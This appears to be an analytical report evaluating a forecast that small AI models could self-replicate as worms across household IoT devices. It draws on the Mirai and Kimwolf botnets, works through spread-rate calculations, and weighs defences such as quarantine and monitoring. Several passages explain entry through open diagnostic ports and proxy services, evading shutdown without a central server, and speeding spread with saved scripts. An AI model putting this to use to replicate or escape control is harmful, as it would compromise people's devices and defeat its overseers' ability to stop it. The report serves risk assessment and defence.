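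The worm's harness did spread, since a new copy of it started on each device. So it is fair to say that a language model directed the worm's replication, but not that the model replicated itself.

The emulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, but a small model with the same skill might run on them and replace the server. Repeating the network test with a small model on the server would not show this. The small model could match GLM-5.2's score, and so fulfil the dated forecast, but Kurtzer's objection would still apply. To answer it, researchers would have to run the small model on each device the worm reached and let that copy direct the next step. Palisade's chain of servers worked this way, although each copy had a data-centre processor.

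The server affects whether the model counts as self-replicating more than how dangerous it is in practice. The operators of ordinary botnets nearly always do some of the work on their own machines, and this doesn't reduce the harm to their victims. But an attacker who relies on a server loses the property that Zhou and Freeman emphasise most, that the replicator would have "no centralized point to shut off".

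### Mirai's list of passwords

Malware has spread through careless default settings on household devices for at least a decade. In 2016, Mirai infected several hundred thousand internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers without sophisticated hacking. Manufacturers had shipped these devices with the same username and password on every unit, and few owners changed them. Some owners could not, because the login was fixed in the device's software.

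A device infected with Mirai contacted internet addresses at random, looking for other devices that offered a remote login. When it found one, it tried usernames and passwords from a built-in list of about 60 factory-default combinations. If a combination worked, the infected device sent the address and login to a server that the operators controlled, and another of their machines installed Mirai on the new device. The new device then began searching too.

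Mirai is a useful comparison for the argument about GLM-5.2's server. Its infected devices found new victims but relied on central machines for installation, and people still call it a worm. The worm in Anthropic's test also qualifies under that looser usage, but it isn't a replicator in Zhou and Freeman's sense, which should need no central machine.

Mirai also shows that finding targets requires little intelligence. A simple program can try a short list of passwords on millions of devices, far faster than a language model could reason about each one. A real AI worm would probably use ordinary code for the search and the model only for installation and unexpected errors. Anthropic's choice to make entry easy therefore looks reasonable if the purpose was to measure what a language model adds.

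### How Kimwolf got behind the router

Kimwolf is closer to the forecast's scenario because it mainly targeted cheap Android TV boxes. *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, by the security firm Synthient, reports that Kimwolf became active in early August 2025 and had infected more than two million devices by the end of the year.

It succeeded by combining two weaknesses, one of which was in the boxes. Android includes a diagnostic service that lets a manufacturer control a device remotely during production and testing. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Benjamin Brundage, Synthient's founder, bought several of the models that appeared most often in the botnet and found that nearly all of them came from the factory with this service switched on. The service accepted connections without a login and gave whoever connected full administrative control. Red Code identifies the same service as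 the entry point on Anthropic's emulated devices, so the port that Kurtzer criticised is a reasonably accurate copy of a real one.

An open port on a TV box is normally of little use to a remote attacker, because home routers let devices connect out to the internet but block most connections that start outside. Kimwolf's operators got past this through residential proxy services, businesses that route their customers' internet traffic through other people's homes so that it seems to come from there. The proxy software may be hidden in a free phone app or preinstalled on a cheap TV box, often without the owner's knowledge.

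A proxy service is supposed to pass its customers' traffic to the internet and keep them out of the home network, but many services did not enforce this properly. Kimwolf's operators could therefore connect to a device in a home as though they were on the same Wi-Fi, find the open diagnostic service and install their malware. Krebs on Security gives the example of a guest whose phone contains a proxy app. By the time the guest goes home after a few days on the household's Wi-Fi, the TV box and the digital photo frame are part of the botnet.

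In early December 2025, Brundage estimated that Kimwolf had nearly doubled in a week through a single proxy company, IPIDEA. After one attempt to take down its control servers, Kimwolf grew back from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days.

The subheading of Engadget's 31 October feature, *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Kimwolf supports this as far as getting into devices is concerned, because it took control of two million badly made gadgets without needing a language model. The new elements in Zhou and Freeman's scenario are that the infected devices would run a model, adapt to unfamiliar hardware and work without a control server.

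Kimwolf is weaker evidence that devices can infect one another. According to Synthient and Krebs on Security, the operators ran the scanning themselves and sent their attacks in through the proxy services. Infected boxes were mainly useful for carrying traffic and attacking websites. Kimwolf therefore shows that millions of devices are vulnerable to anyone who can reach them, but it doesn't show that one TV box can easily reach another.

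### From one home to the next

Anthropic's network differs most from real life in the route between homes. GLM-5.2's worm could find seven more devices on the network where it started. A worm in a flat with one cheap TV box might find no other device it could use, and even in a house with three boxes, it would run out of targets after the third.

A worm could leave the home by looking for devices that are directly visible from the internet, as Mirai did, or by using a proxy service, as Kimwolf's operators did as paying customers. To use a proxy service, an autonomous replicator would have to open and pay for an account, steal somebody else's access, or find proxy software with a flaw it could exploit without an account. Anthropic's network test measured none of this. In the AI Security Institute's earlier tests, models could not get past financial companies' identity checks, so just opening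 an account might be an obstacle for a small model without human help.

The route that Kimwolf used is also more restricted than it was. Synthient warned 11 proxy companies on 17 December 2025, and IPIDEA blocked access to home networks on 28 December. Another large company, Oxylabs, told Brundage that it was making changes too. These fixes protect vulnerable TV boxes without any change to the boxes, but the boxes would be exposed again if another proxy company made the same mistake. Most of the boxes remain unpatched, since off-brand manufacturers have little reason to send out updates.

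An attacker needs to get only a short instruction past a home router, which makes the size of the model's weights a smaller obstacle. Home routers do not normally stop a device from downloading a file, so an infected device could fetch a public model itself.

### How many devices are this open

Synthient examined exposed devices in IPIDEA's pool and found that 67% of the Android devices among them accepted connections without a login. Many devices are in such a pool because they are the kind that comes with unwanted software installed, so the share among all Android devices must be far lower.

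Synthient also found about six million vulnerable internet addresses. IPIDEA advertised more than 100 million proxy endpoints at the time, so up to about 6% of its pool may have been open to attack. The number of vulnerable devices could well be smaller than six million, because home addresses change. Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week from Kimwolf's roughly two million devices, or six per device. At that ratio, six million addresses would represent only one million devices. If the scan was quick, fewer addresses would have changed during it, and the number of devices would be closer to six million, or even higher if some homes had several.

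Each of these numbers is a tiny share of all IoT devices. A commonly quoted estimate puts the world total at around 20 billion. Two million is 0.01% of that, and six million is 0.03%. Including devices that still have default passwords, like the ones Mirai infected, would raise the share, perhaps a lot, but there is no good current count of those. GLM-5.2's method of entry would very probably not work on a smart oven picked at random from a reputable shop.

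However, a worm can skip the 9,999 devices in 10,000 that are locked, because checking whether a port is open takes only a moment. Kurtzer's objection about the missing password therefore implies fewer possible victims, but not necessarily a lower success rate on those that remain, and two million victims would be a very serious outbreak. The low share of unlocked devices matters more for a worm that can reach only the devices in one home, since most homes would have none it could enter.

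Even open devices may not stay on long enough for a model to be set up. The Chinese security firm XLab, quoted by Krebs on Security, pointed out that owners switch TV boxes off at night and leave them off during holidays, so the infected devices were never all online together. Kimwolf could tolerate that because its software was small and quick to install. Setting up Gemma 4 on the TV boxes would take at least 71 hours by the lower estimate, which spans three nights when the owner might switch the box off.

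### What the upper bound covers

Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound, conceding that real devices would be harder than the emulated ones, but they do not say how much harder. An 80% success rate under easy conditions could drop to 50% in real homes, or to zero. The press coverage would have been more useful if it had described the 80% as a ceiling and the real rate as unknown.

The bound also applies only to GLM-5.2 with the harness that Anthropic used. A better harness or a later model could do better, even on harder devices. And a worm can grow without reliably filling a network of eight devices. If each attempt to copy itself to a real TV box succeeded only 20% of the time, a worm would almost never infect seven devices in a row. But if each copy could make ten attempts before the device's owner removed it, it would produce two new copies on average, and the number of infected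 devices would rise.

That example assumes that each copy can reach ten open devices and has time to try them all. Anthropic's network already met both conditions, but an estimate of the real rate would have to start by examining how far they hold for real devices. Researchers could make such an estimate cheaply by buying a dozen different TV boxes, leaving them on their factory settings, putting them behind separate routers in a closed laboratory, and repeating the test.

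### What is left of each claim

Almost none of this criticism weakens the forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's level in the simplified tests by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman defined the target by those tests, so small models will face the same unlocked port, emulators and instructions. Harder tests would lower GLM-5.2's score as well as the small models' scores.

The missing password probably makes small models look better relative to larger ones. When Palisade's agents had to find a flaw and obtain a login, Qwen3.6-27B got in far less often than Claude Opus 4.6. A small model could therefore equal a larger one in Anthropic's network and still be much worse at breaking into protected devices. That would not make the end-of-2026 forecast wrong, but it would make a match less alarming than it sounds.

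The broader claim, that small models may be months away from being able to self-replicate on commercial IoT devices, has much weaker support. Anthropic's network contained no commercial products. The 15 TV boxes were real, but the researchers did the installation themselves. Many boxes on the market are open to access, so the claim remains plausible for a small, badly made part of the market. The tests give almost no support for extending it to smart ovens, which Zhou and Freeman also mention.

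The claim that small weight-based replicators may be possible "soon after" the year-end milestone depends on the most untested steps. A small model would have to run on weak devices while directing the spread, cope with differences between those devices, and find a way from one home into another. The claim is cautious and could still turn out to be true, but a good score in the emulated network wouldn't show that a model can do any of these things, so it is a poor reason to expect such replicators within a few months.

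A cruder worm looks closer than the one in the forecast, because it would not need better small models. An attacker could run a model like GLM-5.2 on a rented server and have it direct infections on devices that need no login, much as in Anthropic's test, using Kimwolf's methods to reach them. This would not be self-replicating AI by Kurtzer's standard, and defenders could stop the spread by finding the server. However, Kimwolf's operators were back at two million devices within days of losing their own servers.

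## How fast could such a replicator spread, and could it be stopped?

A replicator that had to work out for itself how to break into each device would spread slowly, probably taking months to reach Kimwolf's two million devices. Defenders could probably contain an outbreak that slow, but they would struggle to find and remove every copy.

### What "a doubling time of days" measures

Zhou and Freeman write that a replicator "may be slow (with a doubling time of days)", meaning the number of running copies may take days to double.

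The estimate seems to be based on the set-up times of 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. Red Code describes these ranges as the time needed to prepare devices for inference. Set-up time equals doubling time only if every copy makes one new copy per set-up, never fails and always has another device within reach. In that case, the number of copies would double every 1.2 to 2.1 days for Qwen3.5-9B and every 3 to 6.3 days for Gemma4-26B-A4B, which is consistent with the estimate of "days".

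Failed attempts lengthen the doubling time. Without notes from earlier attempts, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded at set-up 45% of the time. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, 100 copies become 145, rather than 200, after one round of attempts. Doubling then takes almost two rounds, or 52 to 95 hours.

The Gemma range of 71 to 150 hours could refer to one TV box or to all 15 boxes that shared a copy in Anthropic's demonstration. It makes more sense for all 15. If each box took that long and a copy prepared them one after another, doubling would take 44 to 94 days, which is too long to be described as "days".

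Nearly all of the 71 hours must go on the model reading error messages and writing commands. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second could send the 13 GB model in about an hour and a half, or 2% of that time, and scanning a home network takes minutes. A faster connection would therefore hardly speed up the worm, while a model that needed half as many tokens would nearly halve the doubling time.

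### Growing to the size of Kimwolf

If each copy of the Gemma model takes up 15 boxes, a network of two million boxes holds about 133,000 copies. Starting from one copy, reaching that number takes about 17 doublings (2¹⁷ is 131,072).

| Time per set-up | 17 doublings if every set-up succeeds | If 45% of set-ups succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours (Qwen, low estimate) | 20 days | 37 days |
| 51 hours (Qwen, high estimate) | 36 days | 67 days |
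| 71 hours (Gemma, low estimate) | 50 days | 94 days |
| 150 hours (Gemma, high estimate) | 106 days | 198 days |

The Qwen rows assume that each copy of Qwen also occupies 15 boxes. If a copy needed only two, the same network would hold a million copies, and the worm would need three more doublings to fill the network.

Most of the worm's growth comes at the end of the period. Halfway through, it would have about 360 copies on 5,400 machines, few enough for defenders to deal with if they noticed. For the Gemma model with no failures, the halfway point comes after 25 to 53 days.

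Zhou and Freeman equate the full network to at most about 40 H100 processors. At the speed of Anthropic's 15 boxes, 133,000 copies would together produce about 52,000 tokens a second, or 1,300 per H100. Zhou and Freeman presumably say "at most" because home devices go offline and home connections are slow.

This much computing power would be modest for a botnet of two million devices, and it would be split among 133,000 very slow agents that could not combine their speed. The network would therefore be nearly useless for a hard problem that needs one long line of reasoning. It would be better suited to trying to infect many devices at once, as a worm does.

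A shortage of vulnerable devices would slow the spread, but only late in the outbreak. Suppose two million boxes are open to attack and the worm picks targets among them at random. Once it has infected half of them, half of its attempts hit boxes already infected. In the standard growth model, the worm takes the full 17 doubling times to reach half the boxes and about 20 to reach 90%. For the Gemma model, that means 60 to 126 days.

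### The Mirai quarantine experiment

Removing infections could slow the worm much earlier, and there is good evidence on how quickly they disappear from people's homes. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied 220 customers of a medium-sized European internet provider who had devices infected with Mirai, including 123 in a randomised trial that ran between November 2017 and April 2018.

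The provider quarantined 40 customers in a "walled garden", where they could reach only 41 approved websites. If they tried to visit any other site, they saw a page about the infection with steps for removing it. Another 40 customers got the same advice by email. The remaining 43 were not notified for 14 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean within 5 days | Clean within 14 days | Median time to clean |
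|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 88% | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 55% | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notification | 43 | 60% | 74% | 66 hours |

A customer counted as clean only after also staying out of the infection data for another 21 days. The email made no detectable difference. Quarantine had an 18-point advantage over no notification, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points.

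Surprisingly, many infections ended even when customers received no warning. Mirai runs only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removes it, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and put them back online, six caught Mirai again within an hour on average, and a router was reinfected in under two minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five showed another infection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference.

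Customers could fix the problem without understanding it. About a third of those in quarantine told the provider they had run antivirus software on their PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. But about 40% also mentioned disconnecting a device, which works. In an earlier study of 1,208 quarantined customers, Çetin, Altena and colleagues found that 71% of those who released themselves had cleaned up the infection during their first quarantine, even though they could have left without doing anything.

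### Whether removal could outpace a slow worm

An outbreak grows if each infection causes more than one new infection before it ends. The trial's figures allow a rough calculation for a worm that people remove as quickly as Mirai. At 71 hours per set-up, a copy has time for four set-ups in 14 days, and it completes each one only if its device is still infected at that point. Adding up the four chances gives the average number of new copies:

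| Time per set-up | New copies in 14 days, no notification | New copies in 14 days, quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 3.9 to 6.2 | 1.1 to 3.0 |
| 51 hours | 1.9 to 3.1 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| 71 hours | 1.2 to 1.7 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| 150 hours | 0.5 to 0.8 | about 0.2 |

Each cell is a range because the study gives the share of devices still infected only for certain times. The calculation overstates the worm's spread by assuming that every set-up succeeds and that a new target is always available. It slightly understates the spread by ignoring infections that last beyond 14 days, and the quarantine column assumes that providers find every infected home.

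On these figures, a worm at the fast end of the Qwen range would grow even under quarantine, while one at the slow end of the Gemma range might die out without intervention. Between those extremes, at doubling times of two or three days, quarantine could make the difference between an outbreak that grows and one that doesn't. Mirai spread far too fast for ordinary removal to stop it.

A model split over 15 boxes is much more fragile than the table suggests, because losing any box stops the copy. If each box had a 40% chance of staying infected for five days, as in the group that heard nothing, the chance of all 15 lasting that long would be about one in a million. The worm would have to keep replacing lost boxes with spares, which would leave fewer boxes for growth.

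On the other hand, a weight-based replicator might survive a restart, because on most devices it would have to keep its gigabytes of weights in permanent storage. In the laboratory tests, Mirai's file was still on one of the seven devices after a restart, although Mirai was no longer running. If the replicator's weights and harness were still in place, it could resume without repeating days of work, provided something started it again. If they were lost, a restart would set it back days, compared with minutes for Mirai.

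### How hard it would be to shut down

Zhou and Freeman stress that a worm that runs its own model has no central server to shut off. But the worm still has to get the weights from somewhere and, if the model is split, keep the model's parts in contact.

The worm can get the weights in two ways, and defenders can look for signs of both. If every new device downloads them from a public site, the site can look for downloads from TV boxes and limit them, at least until the worm switches to another site. If the worm instead copies the weights from device to device, an infected home has to upload gigabytes to another home, which few households do. The internet provider can see the size and destination of such a transfer even when encryption hides the contents.

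Transfer size alone isn't conclusive evidence that a model is spreading. A household watching 4K video at 7 GB an hour downloads as much as the whole Gemma model in under two hours. If the model is split across 15 boxes, each needs only about 0.9 GB, as much as seven or eight minutes of that video. An internet provider would have a better chance of detecting the replicator by looking for unusual patterns, such as a television that uploads all night to strangers' homes.

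A split model produces that kind of pattern while it runs. If each box sends the next one 3,000 two-byte numbers per token, it sends about 200 MB a day. That is very little data, but it flows around the clock between homes that have no other connection to each other.

The boxes must also find each other, and defenders can exploit that. GameOver Zeus was a botnet of Windows computers that passed instructions from machine to machine. In 2014 police and security companies disrupted it, partly by feeding the infected machines false addresses for the others. A replicator might resist this better if its model could detect the false addresses and respond, though at 0.39 tokens a second it would do so slowly.

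It seems safe to expect that some copies of an AI worm would survive attempts to eradicate it, because Mirai survived them with no intelligence at all. Çetin and colleagues counted 96 million internet addresses showing Mirai activity between January 2016 and April 2018, spread over more than 21,000 networks in 232 countries and territories. (The number of devices was far smaller, because many devices change address.) Almost 88% of the addresses belonged to home broadband providers, each of which can disconnect only its own customers. At the end of the trial, the provider that took part still had nearly 80 infected addresses a day.

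### What the proposed defences would catch

Red Code's account of the research lists monitoring as the first defence, covering large model transfers and unexpected traffic between devices. Internet providers are best placed to monitor homes, but they would miss a model that spread within one household, because that traffic never leaves the home. They would also find it hard to spot a small model that fits on one device, since it needs no constant contact with other homes and its download could look like an ordinary software update.

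The Mirai study gives two reasons to doubt that providers would act on infections. On a typical day, the outside service that reported infections to the provider detected only about 10% of the infected addresses that the researchers could see. The service relied partly on Mirai's noisy scanning, so a replicator that contacted only a few devices a day would be harder to detect. Quarantine is also expensive for the provider. About half of the quarantined customers contacted the help desk, and some who ran small businesses from home complained that they couldn't work. The provider has to handle these requests and complaints, while most of the benefit goes to people on other networks.

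Red Code also suggests watching for abnormal use of Android's diagnostic service and for inference running for hours on a consumer device. A provider can block internet connections to the diagnostic port, which would stop the simplest attacks, but it can't see an attack from a phone on the same Wi-Fi. Spotting long-running inference requires monitoring software on the device, which a manufacturer that ships a TV box with its diagnostic port open is unlikely to add.

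Honeypots, decoy devices that defenders leave open on purpose, look more promising against a slow worm than against a fast one. Defenders would get a copy of the harness and learn which model the worm uses. A honeypot designed to fail at the last step of installation could also occupy a copy of the Gemma model for days, whereas Mirai lost seconds on a decoy.

Better default security would reduce the number of targets. Since April 2024, UK law has required the password on a new consumer device to be unique to that device or chosen by the user. If every country had enforced such a rule before 2016, Mirai's list of factory passwords would have been nearly useless.

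The law would do less against the worm in Anthropic's test, which entered through a service that required no password, because a rule about passwords doesn't obviously cover such a service. The law also doesn't apply to devices people bought before it took effect, and it is hard to enforce against an unknown brand that sells from abroad through an online marketplace. It requires manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates, but sets no minimum period.

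Updates could in principle fix the remaining vulnerabilities. However, *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) puts IoT appliances among the systems whose flaws are easy to find but hard or impossible to patch. Unplugging is the only reliable fix for many cheap TV boxes.

### Compared with an ordinary worm

An ordinary worm is much faster because its programmer has worked out the attack in advance, so it would reach the easy targets first. Any malware that scans for a TV box that accepts anyone's commands can infect it, and some malware then closes the security hole to keep other malware out. A replicator that needed three days per set-up would often reach these boxes after other malware had taken them over.

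An AI worm's advantage is that it could spread to devices that ordinary worms can't use. According to the Ars Technica report quoted by Slashdot, an AI worm, unlike Mirai, could tailor both its method of attack and the software it installs to each target. If defenders blocked one way in, a conventional worm would stop spreading until its programmer released a new version, whereas an AI worm might find another way without help. Anthropic did not test this in its experiments.

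A worm that combines the two designs is more worrying. It has to work out how to infect each type of device only once, because it can save the commands that worked as a script and send the script along with the weights. Later boxes of the same type might take two hours each, mostly for the transfer. At that rate, 17 doublings would take about a day and a half instead of 50 to 106 days, as long as the worm could reach enough identical boxes. "A doubling time of days" is a fair estimate for a worm attacking unfamiliar devices, but defenders might have less time once it has a working script for a popular model of TV box.

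## Had small models reached the forecast level by early December 2026?

One small model had caught up with GLM-5.2 on a general benchmark index before Anthropic made its forecast, although a newer, harder version of the index makes the match less certain. Zhou and Freeman forecast that a small model could match GLM-5.2 at replication, and by early December there was no public evidence that one could.

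### What would count as success

The forecast can be checked directly, or indirectly by seeing whether a small model scores at least as high as GLM-5.2 on the measure behind the trend. 虎嗅网 identifies that measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Zhou and Freeman therefore extended a trend in general ability rather than in results from their own replication tests. Open models below 30 billion parameters gained about 13.7 ECI points a year, or 3 points between 12 October and 31 December. For the trend line to reach GLM-5.2's score by the end of the year, it must have been only about 3 points below that score when the post came out.

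The direct way to check is to run the eight-device test with a small model in place of GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman describe the level to be matched as "capable of end to end replication", which is open to interpretation. It could mean that a small model has to fill the network only once or, more strictly, that it has to do so about as often as GLM-5.2, which succeeded in four out of five trials. The stricter reading fits the word "match" better.

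A model released by 31 December would count even if nobody tested it until January, because the forecast is about what small models can do by the end of 2026.

To meet the broader claim about commercial IoT devices, a small model would have to spread across real devices instead of emulators, but a demonstration in a closed laboratory would be enough.

A working replicator outside a laboratory would be the clearest confirmation of the "soon after" claim. Investigators would have to find a small model's weights on the infected devices and show that the model running there had directed the next infection. A botnet whose operators merely rented out its devices to run somebody's model wouldn't qualify, nor would a worm directed by a large model on a server. The lack of a working replicator outside a laboratory in December doesn't count against the claim, which is about what may be possible after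 the year-end milestone.

### A match from before the forecast

Alibaba released an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters in August 2026. It scored 52 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (max)* lists a score of 51 on version 4.1 for GLM-5.2, the larger model. The two models performed about the same, as a one-point difference across slightly different versions of the index means little.

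The small model came out one and a half to two and a half months after GLM-5.2's weights, sooner than the three to nine months that Epoch AI's older figures suggested.

This match also makes Anthropic's date look odd, since it dates from August and Zhou and Freeman expected one in December. One possible explanation is that ECI uses a different mix of benchmarks, on which Qwen3.8 27B does less well. Another is that a trend line fitted to many models can be well below the best of them. Zhou and Freeman may also have fitted the line before Qwen3.8 27B had an ECI score. ECI scores for both models would help show which explanation is right, but searches in early December found none.

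Press accounts name Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B as the small models in Anthropic's experiments, and do not mention Qwen3.8 27B. If Zhou and Freeman left it out of the network test, they missed the most obvious candidate to match GLM-5.2, which was already available in October. If they included it, it presumably failed, because they wrote that small models still make mistakes when they combine the steps. That failure would be better evidence than any argument could provide that a match on a general index is not enough.

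### What the harder index changed

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4 of the index with version 5, which dropped three of the old tests, added two and made others harder. Private test sets or held-out answers now account for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the questions. Scores fell sharply, so version 5 scores can't be compared with version 4 scores.

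Several small or nearly small models have version 5 scores. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers a model from the research team of BOSS Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment platform. An Artificial Analysis article of 2 December 2026 covers MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from OpenBMB, a laboratory that Tsinghua University's language-processing group founded with a Chinese company. Both articles use Meta's Muse Glimmer for comparison. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

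| Model | Released | Parameters | Index v4.1 | Index v5 | Points behind GLM-5.3 on v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 744 billion | 51 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | by late October 2026 | – | – | 32 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | 52 | 20 | 12 |
| Muse Glimmer | by early November 2026 | 30 billion | – | 6 | 26 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | early November 2026 | 33 billion (over the limit) | – | 20 | 12 |
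| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | early December 2026 | 15 billion | – | 11 | 21 |

The most useful number would be GLM-5.2's score on version 5, but Artificial Analysis did not highlight it. It is probably between 20 and 32. The low end assumes that the new tests were equally hard on both models, so that GLM-5.2 dropped to about 20, like Qwen3.8 27B. The high end assumes that GLM-5.2 did not beat its successor, GLM-5.3. So on version 5, Qwen3.8 27B could be level with GLM-5.2 or as much as 12 points behind.

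The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points on version 4.3 of the index to 12 on version 5, even counting an open model whose weights had not yet been released. This would be expected if developers had tuned open models to public benchmarks, as Epoch AI warned. But harder tests also spread out models that had bunched near the top of easier ones, so the wider lead doesn't prove such tuning.

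None of the newer models in the table beat the record for small models. Nanbeige4.3-33B equalled Qwen3.8 27B but is too big to count as small, and MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scored 9 points less. Inkling 2 Mini, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, also scored 20, so it would not have set a record whatever its size. The comparison is incomplete, and a new small model in Google's Gemma series or from the French company Mistral may have done better. If none did, the record had stood for over three months. That would not be unusual, because earlier records on GPQA Diamond came an average of 2.7 months apart and some gaps were longer.

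### Same score, different skills

Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B have the same version 5 score, but Artificial Analysis found that they are good at different things:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3.8 27B | Nanbeige4.3-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | tasks on a computer's command line | 6% | 30% |
| AutomationBench-AA | automating work in business software | 48% | 53% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | code changes good enough for a real project to accept | 15% | 11% |
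| CritPt v2, hard questions | research-level physics | 4% | 16% |
| HLE-Diamond | expert questions from many fields | 15% | 7% |

The command-line result is the most relevant to a replicator. The Nanbeige model did five times as well as the Qwen model on that test, a difference their overall scores don't show. The Qwen model's advantage in FrontierCode matters less here because that benchmark rewards code a project's maintainers would want to keep, and a worm's installation only has to work.

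Qwen3.8 27B's score of 6% is low for a model that had supposedly caught up with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored 78%, but on the older Terminal-Bench v2.1, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The best result on version 4.0 was 67%, from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model whose weights were still unreleased in late October. If Zhou and Freeman's prediction depends more on command-line skill than on general ability, Qwen3.8 27B may be a long way from fulfilling it.

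Nanbeige4.3-33B looks like the better candidate for the network test, but it exceeds the forecast's limit by 3 billion parameters, so a success with it would not formally confirm the forecast. Such a success would still be nearly the same warning about self-replication, because the extra parameters make little practical difference. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights need 16.5 GB of memory, compared with 15 GB for a model at the limit, and Artificial Analysis considers it small enough for a laptop.

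A match on ECI would have the same weakness as a match on the Intelligence Index. 虎嗅网 points out that an ECI score is not a success rate for attacks. Even a good command-line score comes from separate tasks, whereas the network test requires seven working installations, each of which must start the next copy.

### Whether these models suit small devices

Much work would still remain between the year-end milestone and a replicator on household devices, partly because the newer models generate so many tokens. Qwen3.8 27B used about 110,000 output tokens per task on version 5 of the index, and Nanbeige4.3-33B used about 158,000. At the 0.39 tokens a second that Anthropic got from 15 TV boxes, generating 110,000 tokens would take 78 hours.

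Even that is too optimistic, because Anthropic measured speed with a model that uses 3.8 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3.8 27B is dense and uses all 27 billion. It needs about seven times as much calculation per token, so the same task could take around three weeks.

MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B would suit the boxes much better. It uses only 2.77 billion parameters per token, and its weights need 7.5 GB at 4 bits, which would fit on three boxes with room left for Android. Artificial Analysis also found that it uses fairly few tokens, 84,000 per task. A task takes about 10 minutes on OpenBMB's servers and would take 60 hours at the speed of the TV boxes, or perhaps a little less because the model is lighter than the one Anthropic ran.

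But it scores only 11. So in early December the small models closest to GLM-5.2 were dense models, which run worst on cheap devices, and the model best suited to them was much less capable. A dense model could fulfil the dated forecast by completing the network test from a server without bringing a TV-box worm much closer.

### Repeat tests and real worms

General news searches on 6 December 2026 for Anthropic's post found no repeat of the eight-device test on a newer small model, no follow-up by Zhou or Freeman, and no confirmed small replicator outside a laboratory. The Dispute Index, which tracks the argument over the post, listed only the original publication in its timeline when it last updated the page on 19 October.

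This is fairly weak evidence that nobody has repeated the test. The searches were for coverage of the post, so they could have missed a technical paper that didn't mention it. Anthropic or the developer of a small model could also have run the test without publishing anything.

The absence of reports is stronger evidence against a large outbreak of a real worm than against a small one. An AI worm running on two million TV boxes would probably have made the news within weeks, because it would be the first of that size. One on a few hundred boxes could easily have gone unnoticed, or a security company could have mistaken it for ordinary malware.

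Zhou and Freeman didn't expect a working worm this soon. 华尔街见闻 quotes the end of their post, where they compare AI worms with the coding agents of 2024 and see the same early signs of life. Those agents were unreliable but became widely useful within about two years. The comparison suggests rapid improvement from a poor start, which is compatible with an uneventful December.

### The remaining weeks

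With 25 days left, the end-of-2026 forecast could still come true, or could already have come true without anybody knowing. Qwen3.8 27B might pass the network test if someone tried it, especially with a harness that kept notes between attempts. Its poor command-line score makes a pass unlikely, but not enough to rule one out without a test.

A better small model could also appear before the end of the year. If new records arrive at random, 2.7 months apart on average, the chance of at least one in 25 days is about 26%. The pace in late 2026 may be faster than that older average. But a new record might be only a point or two higher, and somebody would still have to test the model on replication.

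So there will probably be no public answer by 31 December. If a new model beat GLM-5.2 on ECI, that would show that Zhou and Freeman had extrapolated their trend line accurately, but they would still have to show that the line predicts replication.
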